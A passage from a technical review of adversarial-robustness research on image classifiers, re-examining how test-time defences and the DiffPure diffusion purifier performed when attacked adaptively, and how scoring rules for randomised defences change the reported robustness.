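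The argument does not apply to defences that don't meet the conditions. A randomised purifier such as DiffPure breaks the second condition, and defences that optimise the input or the model during prediction break the third. The benchmark's designers list a standard evaluation for defences that adapt at test time as possible future work. An AutoAttack score for such a defence lacks the support it has for a static network, even when the attack runs on the whole system.

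## Nine test-time defences attacked again in 2022

RobustBench excludes test-time defences, so in 2022 each research team was still choosing its own attacks for them. To check the resulting figures, Croce and colleagues at the University of Tübingen, DeepMind and Everyday Robots attacked nine recent defences again, all of which run an iterative computation on every image. All nine were less robust than published. Five were added to static networks that were already robust, and none of these made its network more robust.

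### Changing the image or changing the network

Croce and colleagues sort test-time defences by what they alter during a prediction. Seven of the nine are purifiers:

- Hedge defence, which Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, moves the image in the direction that raises the classifier's loss for all labels at once.
- The anti-adversary layer moves the image so that the classifier becomes more confident in the label it already prefers. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*.
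- Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021), in *AID-Purifier*, trained a second network to detect attacked images. Their purifier changes the image until that network rates an attack as unlikely.
- Mao and colleagues (2021) use a contrastive loss, which compares randomly altered views of the image with each other and with views of other images.
- A method by Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2020) adjusts the image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it.
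- Qian and colleagues (2021) take a single step towards what a discriminator network classifies as clean.
- Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), by Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), adds noise and removes it again in ten steps with a denoising network.

The other two change the network's internal computation. SODEF, by Kang and colleagues (2021), inserts a layer that solves a differential equation with stable points, so that the solution should return to them after a small disturbance. Chen, Li and Zhang (2021) add corrections to the output of each layer and optimise them separately for every image.

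Both kinds are appealing because a defence that reacts to the input could intervene heavily on attacked images and very little on clean ones. Similar methods had already helped classifiers cope with natural damage such as blur and noise. But the optimisation loop in these defences can also obfuscate the gradients.

### Threat model and results

Croce and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker and kept to any threat model that a paper or its code specified. For example, the code for Mao's defence takes its comparison images from the batch under attack, so the attacker could alter the whole batch.

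The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (2/255 for Chen's method). Most tests used 1,000 images. The attacks combined existing tools (APGD, BPDA, EOT, transfer attacks and a label-only attack) in a different way for each defence. "Static" is the robust accuracy of the same classifier without the defence, and "time" is the slowdown relative to that classifier.

| Defence | Changes | Time | Reported | Re-measured | Static | Gain over static |
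|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang (SODEF) | network | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | −1.7 |
| Wu (hedge defence) | image | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | −2.0 |
| Alfarra (anti-adversary) | image | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 |
| Hwang (AID-purifier) | image | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | −5.5 |
| Mao | image | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | −1.0 |
| Qian | image | 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | +4.9 |
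| Yoon (ADP) | image | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | +33.7 |
| Chen | network | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | +5.6 |
| Shi | image | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 |

Chen and colleagues published a figure of about 50%. Croce and colleagues obtained the 34.5% when they rebuilt the defence and repeated the original non-adaptive attack.

In the first five rows, the static networks were adversarially trained and already robust. The re-measured accuracies in these rows are moderately high, but all of the robustness comes from the static networks. In the last four rows, the static networks had little or no robustness. The defences added some, but only ADP added much.

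With 1,000 images, a deficit of one or two points is only 10 to 20 images, which is weak evidence that SODEF, hedge defence or Mao's method does any harm. The evidence against the published gains of about four points for SODEF and Mao's method is much stronger. Both accuracies in each comparison are upper bounds, but evaluators have far more experience attacking static networks than these defences, so a stronger attack is more likely to lower the defended network's accuracy than the static network's.

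### The transfer error

Several of the inflated figures came from the same misunderstanding of AutoAttack. Kang, Mao and Wu had each run attacks on the static network and then fed the resulting images to the defended system. AutoAttack returns the original image if the network misclassified it before any attack and, by default, if the attack fails. An evaluator who feeds this output to another system therefore tests that system largely on clean images.

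The effect is large when the static network is robust. Kang's static network was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. A typical TRADES network classifies about 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and this one's accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.9%. AutoAttack therefore altered only about 31 of every 100 images. It returned about 54 unchanged because it had failed to fool the network, and about 15 because the network already misclassified them.

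Those 31 were also easy to repair. Since AutoAttack stops once the label changes, many of its images lie just past the boundary between two labels, and almost any small disturbance can push them back. Wu and colleagues had themselves found that adding random noise to images from Square Attack lowered its success rate on a TRADES network from 40.55% to 32.21%. The success rate of PGD, which keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, generally fell by less than four points.

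Croce and colleagues corrected both faults. They ran APGD for 100 steps on every image with three losses, kept the image with the highest loss, and transferred it to the defence whether or not it had fooled the static network. An image that fails to fool the static network often lies close to the decision boundary, where the defence's changes can push it across.

| SODEF on a TRADES network | Static | Transferred AutoAttack | Transferred APGD |
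|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

The same defence on the same images appears to add seven points or subtract almost two, depending on how the evaluator treats failed attacks. A larger version of SODEF used the network from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which has a robust accuracy of 66.56% on its own. Kang and colleagues reported 71.28% for the combination. Transferred APGD lowered this to 65.02%, and taking the worst result for each image across APGD and AutoAttack lowered it to 64.20%.

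Mao's published results already hinted at a problem with the evaluation. The defence's accuracy was 67.79% under AutoAttack, 64.64% under 50 steps of PGD, and 63.83% under an older attack by Carlini and Wagner. AutoAttack is the broadest of the three, so it should not have been the weakest. In the repeat experiment, accuracy was 67.0% under transferred AutoAttack and 63.9% under a version of APGD that returned the worst images it found. Even 63.9% was four points above the static network's accuracy, and only an attack on the whole defence removed the difference.

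### Hedge defence

Hedge defence is itself an attack, run by the defender. Wu and colleagues start from a random point within 8/255 of the incoming image x and take 20 steps of size η = 4/255:

x ← Π( x + η · sign ∇ₓ Σ_c L(f(x), c) )

The sum runs over all labels c, and Π keeps the result within 8/255 of the incoming image. Adversarial training makes the loss for the true label change slowly around each image. The losses for the wrong labels are steeper, so they should contribute most of the gradient. Raising the summed loss should then increase the loss for a wrong label more than for the true one, and the model should again assign an attacked image its true label.

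The summed loss also equals a constant plus the number of labels times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the classifier's output. The defence therefore changes the image to make the classifier's output more confident. This helps if an attacked image is barely misclassified, but if the attacker has pushed it far past the decision boundary, the classifier's most confident prediction nearby may well be wrong.

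The original results are consistent with this. On a robust network by Gowal and colleagues (2020), hedge defence raised accuracy from 71.76% to 83.30% under Square Attack, but only from 69.16% to 71.43% under PGD. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 6.5 points, from 66.16% to 72.66%. When Wu and colleagues counted an image as misclassified if any of their nine attacks succeeded, the gain was 2.5 points. Those attacks targeted the static network, and a separate adaptive attack did not account for the random starting point.

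Croce and colleagues crafted their images against a 5-step version of the hedge defence and tested them on the full version, which takes 21 forward and 20 backward passes. Shortening the defence reduces the work per attack step by a factor of about 3.5, measured in passes. They used BPDA, averaged over 4 random starts, and ran 50 APGD steps towards each of 5 wrong labels. The table gives robust accuracy for three static networks, by Gowal, by Carmon, and by Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020).

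| Static network | Without hedge defence | Images from the static network | Images from the 5-step version | Worst of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Carmon | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

An evaluator using only adversarial images generated on the static network would have reported gains of 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 points, even after correcting the transfer error. The adaptive attack removed nearly all of these gains. The code for hedge defence was not public, so Croce and colleagues wrote their own version. With AutoAttack's default output, it produced an improvement similar to the one reported in the original paper, which suggests that the copy was faithful.

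### The anti-adversary layer

The anti-adversary layer can be analysed without running any attack. Alfarra and colleagues first let the classifier f predict a label ŷ for the incoming image x. Starting from γ = 0, they then take two steps that lower the loss for that predicted label,

γ ← γ − α · sign ∇L( f(x + γ), ŷ ),

and return the classifier's output for x + γ. If an attacked cat makes the classifier answer "lorry", the layer changes the picture so that the classifier becomes more certain of "lorry". The label stays the same, apart from rare numerical accidents that disappear with smaller steps.

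Exactly the same images therefore fool the static classifier and the defended one. In the definition of robust accuracy, the minimum over all permitted changes δ is the same for both, at any budget and under any norm, so the layer cannot add robustness in that sense.

The layer can, however, stall an attack by making the classifier highly confident almost everywhere, which leaves the loss nearly flat. PGD then has no usable gradient, and progress is hard to distinguish from rounding error in the scores that Square Attack relies on. RayS is unaffected because it uses only the predicted label. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced the robust accuracy of both the defended and the static classifier to 66.6%, compared with the published 79.2%. Images crafted on the static classifier with APGD then reduced both to 63.7%, so the 66.6% in the table was still too high.

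Alfarra and colleagues knew that a transfer attack could bypass their layer, and noted that worst-case robustness could not fall below that of the static classifier. They argued that the worst case may matter little in practice, because many commercial services hide their weights. If two classifiers tie in the worst case, they argued, the one that better resists black-box attacks is preferable. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that a simple score-based attack needs more queries against the defended classifier.

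That argument holds for attackers who rely on scores, but RayS is also a black-box attack and needs less information than the attacks the layer resists. Alfarra and colleagues had tried label-only attacks, but these left both versions at 86.0%, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. Croce and colleagues suspect that Alfarra's team used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too early. The layer still gives some protection against attackers who see scores, but it requires eight times the computation per prediction.

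### AID-purifier

Unlike the anti-adversary layer, AID-purifier can change the predicted label, which turned out to help attackers. Hwang and colleagues connect a discriminator, which detects attacks, to two layers inside the classifier. The purifier changes each input in about ten steps to lower the discriminator's estimate that the image was attacked, and the classifier then labels the result. This makes inference 40 times slower.

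The original evaluation relied mostly on images crafted against the static classifier. An adaptive attack that combined the classifier's loss with the discriminator's output had done no better than the non-adaptive one, which was a warning sign. Croce and colleagues ran APGD with BPDA on the whole system, using a budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 12/255 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

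| Dataset | Static | AID-purifier, transferred images | AID-purifier, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| SVHN | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the purifier raises robust accuracy by 6.7 points in the non-adaptive test but lowers it by 5.5 points in the adaptive test. The drop is large enough to suggest that the purifier makes the model less robust, plausibly because it also changes pixels. An attacker who can predict those changes can choose an image that the purifier then pushes further towards a wrong classification than the attacker's own perturbation budget allows.

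SVHN is only an apparent exception. Purification nearly triples the static network's robust accuracy there, but that network was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues could train a static network with more than 40% robust and 86% clean accuracy by ordinary adversarial training. A longer attack, with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, also reduced the robust accuracy with purification from 29.1% to 25.0%, so the first attack had stopped too early.

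### Defences on networks without robustness

The defences by Shi, Chen, Qian and Yoon used static networks with almost no robustness, so those networks could not explain the defences' high scores. In each case, the original attack had missed a way through the defence.

Shi and colleagues reported 51.02% robust accuracy under the single-step fast gradient sign method. This attack often did better than PGD in their tests, which is a standard warning sign. Ordinary BPDA uses only the gradient at the final, purified image. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images, so that the attack pushed the whole sequence towards a wrong label. After 1,000 steps, robust accuracy was 3.7%.

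An adaptive attack can let the defence compute its corrections inside the network, treat them as constants, and take the gradient of the final pass alone. With this approximation, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 34.5% to 9.5%, and under APGD it was 5.6%. Chen and colleagues had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to steer all the corrections to zero and differentiate through their optimisation, but this attack requires neither.

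Most of the apparent robustness of Qian's method came from misleading gradients in its static network. Adversarial images made against a different, adversarially trained model fooled the defence more often than images made against its own static network, which is hard to explain unless the attack on that network was failing. Since the defence takes only one differentiable step, Croce and colleagues backpropagated through it and increased the number of restarts.

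ADP retained the most accuracy under attack. It makes ten noisy copies of the image, cleans each one in ten steps and averages the classifier's outputs, which takes 200 passes through the denoising network. Yoon and colleagues had attacked it with BPDA, although every cleaning step has a usable gradient. APGD with exact gradients, 10 steps and 200 random draws per step reduced robust accuracy from the reported 69.7% to 33.7% (±0.5 points). Clean accuracy on the same images was 86.9%.

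This result is a real gain over a static network with no robustness, but it is poor for 176 times the computation. It is also below the 46% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' static network kept under PGD years earlier.

### Reading robust accuracy beside the baseline and the slowdown

Mao's defence reached 58.4% robust accuracy, but the "static" column shows that this robustness came from the underlying network, an adversarially trained one by Carmon and colleagues. ADP scored much lower but added more to the robustness of its underlying network than Mao's defence did. A reader who wants to deploy a system needs the total robust accuracy, while a researcher deciding which idea to develop needs the difference between that and the static figure.

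Mao's defence also takes 407 times as long as the static network and brings no gain. A server that classifies 10,000 images in one minute with the static network would need almost seven hours with the defence. Wang's smaller network has the same architecture as Carmon's, but better training raised its robust accuracy by nearly eight points without adding time per prediction.

The table's measured times are more informative than pass counts. Shi's method takes 110 forward and 110 backward passes before a final forward pass. If a backward pass takes as long as one to two forward passes, the method should slow inference by a factor of 221 to 331, but the measured factor was 518. Chen's method takes five forward and four backward passes, so the factor should be 9 to 13, but it was 59. Inefficient code and extra computation between passes can add that much, so an optimised version might be considerably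 faster.

Croce and colleagues still leave open the possibility that test-time defences could work. They tested only nine designs, and a defence that adapts to its input has options that a static network lacks. They also suggest that slower inference could become an advantage if the defence's extra computation forces the attacker to do even more computation.

### Recommendations for evaluators

The most effective attack differed from one defence to the next, so the study offers steps to try instead of a fixed test:

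1. Craft images on the static model, and on other robust models, and transfer them to the defended system. Include the highest-loss images from failed attempts.
2. Run a score-based attack such as Square and a label-only attack such as RayS, and check that the defended system does better than the static model under both.
3. Attack the whole defence with gradients wherever possible, using APGD with several losses and restarts.
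4. Where gradients are missing or vanish over many iterations, use BPDA and try more than one stand-in, including the intermediate images.
5. If the defence is random, average with EOT or fix the random seed at each attack step.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and check that it is stronger than the non-adaptive ones.

Fixing the seed helps separate the effects of optimisation and randomness. It reduced the robust accuracy of Mao's defence from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness was probably contributing a little to that accuracy. Step 2 alone would have exposed the weakness of the anti-adversary layer, and it requires no knowledge of how the defence works.

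### Faster methods after the study

Later designers took up the complaint about computing time. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Adaptive Test-Time Defense with Robust Features*, do all the extra work before the first prediction. Most image classifiers turn a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, and a last layer then weighs the features to score each label. Their method, Robust Feature Inference (RFI), edits that last layer:

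1. Run the training images through the network and compute the covariance matrix of their features.
2. Find its eigenvectors uᵢ, the independent directions in which the features vary, and its eigenvalues λᵢ, the amount of variation in each direction.
3. For each label c with weights β_c, give every direction the score λᵢ(β_c · uᵢ)², which is high if the features vary a lot along it and the label depends on it.
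4. Keep the K highest-scoring directions for each label, and remove all the others from the last layer's weights.

The idea is that an attacker can exploit directions that carry little information about real images but still influence the label. Singh and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, keeping the highest-scoring directions maximises a lower bound on robustness.

The edited network has as many parameters as before. On one network, the time per image was 0.376 milliseconds with RFI and 0.378 without, compared with 0.734 for SODEF and 2.974 for the anti-adversary layer. Singh and colleagues also tried a version that recomputes the directions from the test images, which did slightly worse in most comparisons. The network doesn't change after the edit, so RFI is really a static model and AutoAttack is a suitable test for it.

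On Carmon's network, Singh and colleagues report that RFI raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 60.72%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.69% to 89.60%. A search for the best K gave 61.02% under AutoAttack. Both RFI figures under AutoAttack are slightly too high, because the same results list 60.21% and 60.38% under FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and accuracy under all four can't exceed accuracy under one. The gains are therefore at most about 0.7 and 0.9 points.

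The results on smaller networks, under 40-step PGD, are harder to interpret. One adversarially trained network had 42.20% accuracy when PGD attacked it directly, but only 34.80% on images crafted against its RFI version. Another fell from about 40% to 3.92%. Singh and colleagues take these drops as evidence that RFI produces a stronger adversary. The drops also mean that the direct attack greatly overstated the original networks' robustness, so RFI's measured gains of about two points over them are unreliable.

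Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, limit computation at prediction time to two forward passes. They observed that a successful attack shifts activity from the neurons that matter for the true label to those that matter for the wrong one. Their defence ranks the neurons of a late layer by importance for each label, once per network. For each image, the first pass adds a little random noise and produces a provisional label. The second pass suppresses all but the most important neurons for that label, typically keeping 50 of several hundred.

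Kulkarni and Weng describe their method as four times faster than the strongest existing defence, the anti-adversary layer. Their method and SODEF each take twice as long as the static network, and the anti-adversary layer takes 8 times as long. They tested these defences on three static networks and counted a defence as having failed on an image if any of nine attacks succeeded. Three of the attacks ran on the defended system. The other six used images transferred from attacks on the static network, including the highest-loss images from failed attempts.

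| CIFAR-10, worst case over nine attacks | Time | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static network | 1× | 51.01% | 52.45% | 56.12% |
| Hedge defence | 46× | 50.68% | 52.55% | 55.72% |
| SODEF | 2× | 50.67% | 52.95% | 56.05% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 8× | 51.00% | 52.45% | 56.11% |
| Kulkarni and Weng, best version | 2× | 52.35% | 53.36% | 57.88% |

The older defences also make almost no difference on networks that Croce and colleagues had not used. The anti-adversary layer stays within 0.01 points of the static network each time, as expected from its design.

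The new method gains 0.9 to 1.8 points. Under AutoAttack alone, the same version would have gained up to 3.4 points on the third network, so about half of the apparent improvement disappeared under the broader test. The larger of Wang's two networks gained 3.4 points over the smaller for seven times the computation, or about 1.2 points per doubling. The second forward pass therefore gains roughly as much as a larger network would, without new training.

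The remaining gain depends on the noise in the first pass. Without the noise, the third network scored 59.00% under AutoAttack but 56.12% in the worst case, the same as with no defence. Images that fool the static network get a wrong provisional label, so the second pass keeps the wrong neurons.

The direct attacks may also have been too weak. Kulkarni and Weng let gradients flow from the second pass back to the first, but they multiply the first pass's logits by 100 before computing probabilities. Such rescaling can reduce a gradient to zero, so an attack on the whole system may get little information about how to make the provisional label wrong. The transferred images partly make up for this. A stronger test would use images crafted to fool the static network under many random draws of the noise.

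No outside group appears to have published an attack on RFI or on Kulkarni and Weng's method. Researchers have continued to test older methods, and *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) includes hedge defence and the anti-adversary layer in a comparison on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Outside attacks on other recent defences have had large effects. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) tested a method by Fort and Lakshminarayanan on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack succeeded at most 52% of the time and an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85% of the time.

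## DiffPure: a diffusion purifier measured again and again

DiffPure appeared in May 2022, three months after Croce and colleagues had shown that nine test-time defences were weaker than published. Its designers followed much of that study's advice. They attacked the whole system with gradients averaged over random draws, and added a transfer attack and a black-box attack. DiffPure kept 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than any static network they compared it with. At least six teams have since remeasured it at the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and their figures range from 10% to 62%. They differ partly because some attacks were better and partly because the teams used different rules for counting a successful attack on a defence whose answer can change from one run to the next.

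### How DiffPure cleans an image

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. DiffPure starts the same process from a noisy copy of the incoming image x:

1. Mix the image with Gaussian noise z, so that x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1−α) · z. The time t\* runs from 0 for no noise to 1 for pure noise, and α falls as t\* rises.
2. Go back from t\* to 0 in small steps of length Δ. Each step is x ← x + ½β · (x + 2s(x, t)) · Δ + √(βΔ) · z. Here the network s estimates the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable, β is the rate at which noise enters at time t, and z is fresh noise.
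3. Pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses t\* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, and the noise has a standard deviation about five times the largest change an attacker may make to a pixel value. Under that much noise, an attacked picture and an untouched one look much alike. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* proves that the statistical distance between noisy clean images and noisy attacked images never increases as the noise grows. But more noise also destroys more of the picture, so in the experiments robust accuracy rose with t\* and then fell.

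The step length was 0.001, so going back from 0.1 to 0 takes 100 network calls, which must run one after another because each step needs the result of the last. On a V100 processor, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds with the purifier and 0.055 without it, or 190 times as long. On ImageNet, where the designers used t\* = 0.15, it took 17.14 seconds, 276 times as long. The designers themselves ruled out using DiffPure in real time.

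The first paper gives several accuracy figures for the same system. Clean accuracy was measured on the whole test set, and the attacks were run on 512 images.

| DiffPure on CIFAR-10, first paper | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 89.02% |
| AutoAttack images transferred from the bare classifier | 89.58% |
| Square Attack on the whole system | 85.42% |
| BPDA with EOT | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack with gradients through the whole system | 70.64% |

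The transferred images did not measurably reduce DiffPure's accuracy, although they fooled the undefended classifier every time. From this result alone, an evaluator would have concluded that DiffPure had solved the problem on this dataset.

### Better gradients

To compute a gradient for the whole system, an attacker has to go back through 100 network calls, and ordinary software keeps the intermediate values of every call in memory. DiffPure avoids this with the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation from the output back to the input and stores almost nothing. The result is exact in theory, but the solver takes steps of finite length, and the resulting errors can distort the gradient.

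Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, kept ordinary backpropagation and shortened the purification instead. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps as in 100 small ones, but less precisely. They compute gradients through this shorter surrogate process, then test the altered image on the full one. At most twenty steps fitted into 40 GB of memory.

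Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step, DiffPure's robust accuracy on 512 images was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The number of draws and the scoring method were the same in both cases, so the drop of more than 27 points came from the change in gradients.

Robust accuracy also depended on the choice of attack. With the surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left it at 63.60%, almost 17 points higher than PGD did. This is probably because AutoAttack's main component, APGD, uses the measured loss to guide its search, and a high loss against a random defence may be due to chance.

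Lee and Kim also contradicted the first paper's secondary finding that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust. They measured 69.03% robust accuracy for one such classifier on its own and 58.24% with a diffusion purifier in front of it.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, changed both the gradients and the loss. For the gradients they used the same store-and-recompute method as Du and colleagues did later. They also added a second term to the usual classification loss:

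L = L_classifier + λ · (average distance between x(t) and x′(t)),

where x(t) is the image at noise level t on the way into the noise and x′(t) is the image at the same level on the way back. Raising the second term pushes the reconstruction off course at many points along the chain, so the attack depends less on a gradient that has to travel the whole way. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.88%. All the robust accuracies that Kang and colleagues report for DiffPure are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test images and a standard error of about six points.

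That experiment can't separate the effects of the new loss and the new gradients, and later accounts disagree about which gradients it used. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, say that DiffAttack kept the adjoint method for DiffPure, while Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, list it as using a modified short process. More useful evidence comes from later attacks, which did about as well using ordinary losses with exact gradients. When Kassis and colleagues ran both kinds of attack with the same gradient code on ImageNet, DiffAttack's extra loss term made the attack weaker.

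*ADBM* computed gradients through all 100 steps in the same way. It used PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws on 512 images and repeated the attack three times. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.83% and its clean accuracy was 90.49%. Doubling the draws gave a robust accuracy of 45.64% and doubling the PGD steps gave 46.16%, both well within the error bars, so neither setting was limiting the attack. With a faster sampler that needs only five denoising steps, clean accuracy was 92.38% and robust accuracy was 42.16%.

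*ADBM* compares its 45.83% robust accuracy for DiffPure with Lee and Kim's 51.13%. Lee and Kim got that result with a larger classifier, and their smaller one gave 46.84%. Attacking with exact gradients instead of the surrogate therefore lowered robust accuracy by one to five points, depending on which classifier is the fair comparison.

The next table puts these results together. An attack succeeds if a single purification of the final image leads to a wrong label.

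| Evaluation | Attack | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 512 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, short surrogate process | 512 | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | extra loss inside the purifier | 64 (inferred) | 46.88% |
| *ADBM* | PGD, exact gradients | 512 | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradients, 10 steps, 128 draws | 256 | 48.05% |

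Four teams using different attacks measured robust accuracies for DiffPure within about two points of each other. Under this rule, DiffPure's robust accuracy has hardly changed since 2023, and the much lower figures published later depend on a different way of counting.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu et al., 2024) also used exact gradients but reported 62.11% robust accuracy, 15 points higher than Lee and Kim found with an approximate gradient. An attack with exact gradients should not be that much weaker, and Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference to faults in the gradient code. One easily missed fault is that a common software library stores the time t in a slightly different number format from the code that recomputes each step, so the network receives slightly different times during the backward pass. In their test on one image, the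 resulting error was as large as the gradient itself once t\* reached 0.1.

### One try, ten tries or a vote

DiffPure draws new noise for every prediction, so an altered image does not simply fool it or fail to. Let p be the probability that one purification of the image leads to the right label. An evaluator can turn p into a score in at least three ways:

- One try: purify the image once and record the answer. The image counts as robust with probability p.
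- N tries: the attacker submits the same image N times and needs one error. The image survives with probability pᴺ.
- A vote: the defender purifies K copies and returns the most frequent label.

The choice of how to score repeated runs can matter more than the attack. If DiffPure classifies an image correctly 90% of the time, the probability that it does so in all ten tries is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The last column below assumes 11 copies of each image, more than half of which must be classified correctly.

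| Right on one try | Right on all ten tries | Right by a vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 75% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 25% |

If an attack gets repeated tries, any uncertainty in the defence's predictions makes it more likely to succeed. Taking a vote over several runs improves accuracy on images that the defence usually gets right and reduces it on those it usually gets wrong.

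*DiffHammer* (2024) introduced repeated tries into the measurement of DiffPure, modelled on a login system that blocks a user after about ten attempts. Its new attack assumes that some random runs of the purifier share a weakness while others give misleading gradients, so it concentrates on the weak runs instead of averaging over all runs equally.

Kassis and colleagues report that, in the *DiffHammer* experiments, an ordinary full-gradient PGD attack left DiffPure with 36.91% robust accuracy under the ten-try rule, and the new attack left it with 22.66%. Both percentages are consistent with a test set of 512 images. Lee and Kim reported 51.13% for a classifier of the same size when the attack had one try. Roughly half of the fall from 51% to 23% therefore came with the change from one try to ten, and the other half came from the new attack's use of gradients.

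Those gradients were faulty too. According to Kassis and colleagues, the code ran the purifier in small steps but computed gradients for steps twice as long, using images stored from the small ones. The results also suggest a problem. BPDA, which uses a crude stand-in for the purifier, left robust accuracy at 32.81% under the ten-try rule, lower than the supposedly exact PGD attack did. The gap is only about four points, but BPDA also beat PGD on a second purifier.

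With corrected gradients and 256 images, the figures fell again:

| DiffPure on CIFAR-10, larger classifier | Ten tries | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| AutoAttack, exact gradients | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffAttack, exact gradients | 15.63% | 39.45% |
| DiffHammer, exact gradients | 10.16% | 38.28% |

The fall from 22.66% to 10.16% with the DiffHammer attack is due to better gradients, since the scoring rule stayed the same. The BPDA row shows the effect of the scoring rule, as DiffPure looks strong against the same kind of attack when scored by a vote but weak when the attack gets repeated tries.

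Kassis and colleagues conclude that the special attacks add nothing to an ordinary one with correct gradients. This is convincing for the vote, where the three exact-gradient attacks differ by at most three images. Under the ten-try rule, however, DiffHammer fooled DiffPure on 18 more images than AutoAttack did, which is harder to dismiss as noise. DiffHammer searches for weak runs, so it should do best when one bad run is enough, but it brought no gain on the second purifier under either rule.

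The test is also harder than the name "ten tries" suggests. The evaluators purify ten copies after every attack step, run up to 100 steps and stop at the first error, so an image may face 1,000 purifications before it counts as robust. If each purification had only a 0.3% chance of causing an error, the image would pass all 1,000 with probability 0.05. If an attacker then submits the image that caused an error, the defender purifies it with fresh noise and may classify it correctly. Clean accuracy in the same experiments is measured with a single purification, so it doesn't show how many unmodified images would fail the same test. The 17.19% is therefore a poor estimate of what an attacker with ten submissions could achieve.

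Liu and colleagues used a rule closer to that situation. They finished the attack, then purified the final image 20 times and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 results was misclassified. Their attack left DiffPure with a robust accuracy of 56.25%. Kassis and colleagues applied the same rule to an attack with corrected gradients, 20 steps and ten draws per step, and measured 30.86%.

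The right rule depends on the application. If a spam filter or a scanner for illegal images lets people resubmit a picture as often as they like, a defence that errs once in ten runs offers little protection. A camera that captures a road sign only once is closer to the one-try case. A defender can also remove most of the randomness by voting over several runs, which increases inference time.

### What voting costs

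Kassis and colleagues measured purification time for a single CIFAR-10 image on an A100 processor, leaving out the classifier.

| Copies | Time per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.29 s | 89.06% | 35.16% |
| 10 | 6.54 s | 91.02% | 39.45% |
| 128 | 26.53 s | 92.19% | 47.72% |

Purifying ten copies of a small image takes only 24% longer than purifying one, because a single copy leaves most of the processor idle. This saving disappears on a busy server, where the processor could presumably purify 128 different images in the 26.53 seconds it spends on 128 copies of one, or about 0.2 seconds per image. Voting over 128 copies therefore cuts the number of images it can handle by a factor of 128. ImageNet images fill the processor sooner, with one copy taking about 7 seconds and eight copies taking 25.

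The rise in robust accuracy from 35.16% to 47.72% probably overstates the benefit of voting. In the one-copy row, the attack again checks its image after each of 100 steps and stops at the first error, so it benefits from chance errors that a large vote averages out. Lee and Kim found that averaging several purifications raised clean accuracy, by as much as 8 points with 40 runs and stronger noise, but left robust accuracy level. In the 50-copy test by Du and colleagues, robust accuracy fell. Voting helps most untouched images because their p is high. Some attacked images have p above one half and others below, so voting helps some and hurts others, and the effects can cancel.

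Voting also makes evaluation slower. One attack step took about 17 seconds with ten copies and 53 seconds with 128. A 100-step attack therefore takes about 28 or 88 minutes per image, and attacking 256 images takes about 5 or 16 days on one processor if no attack succeeds early. The slowdown does little to protect the defender, since an attacker can prepare the image in advance and needs only one that works.

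### Why BPDA fails on diffusion purifiers

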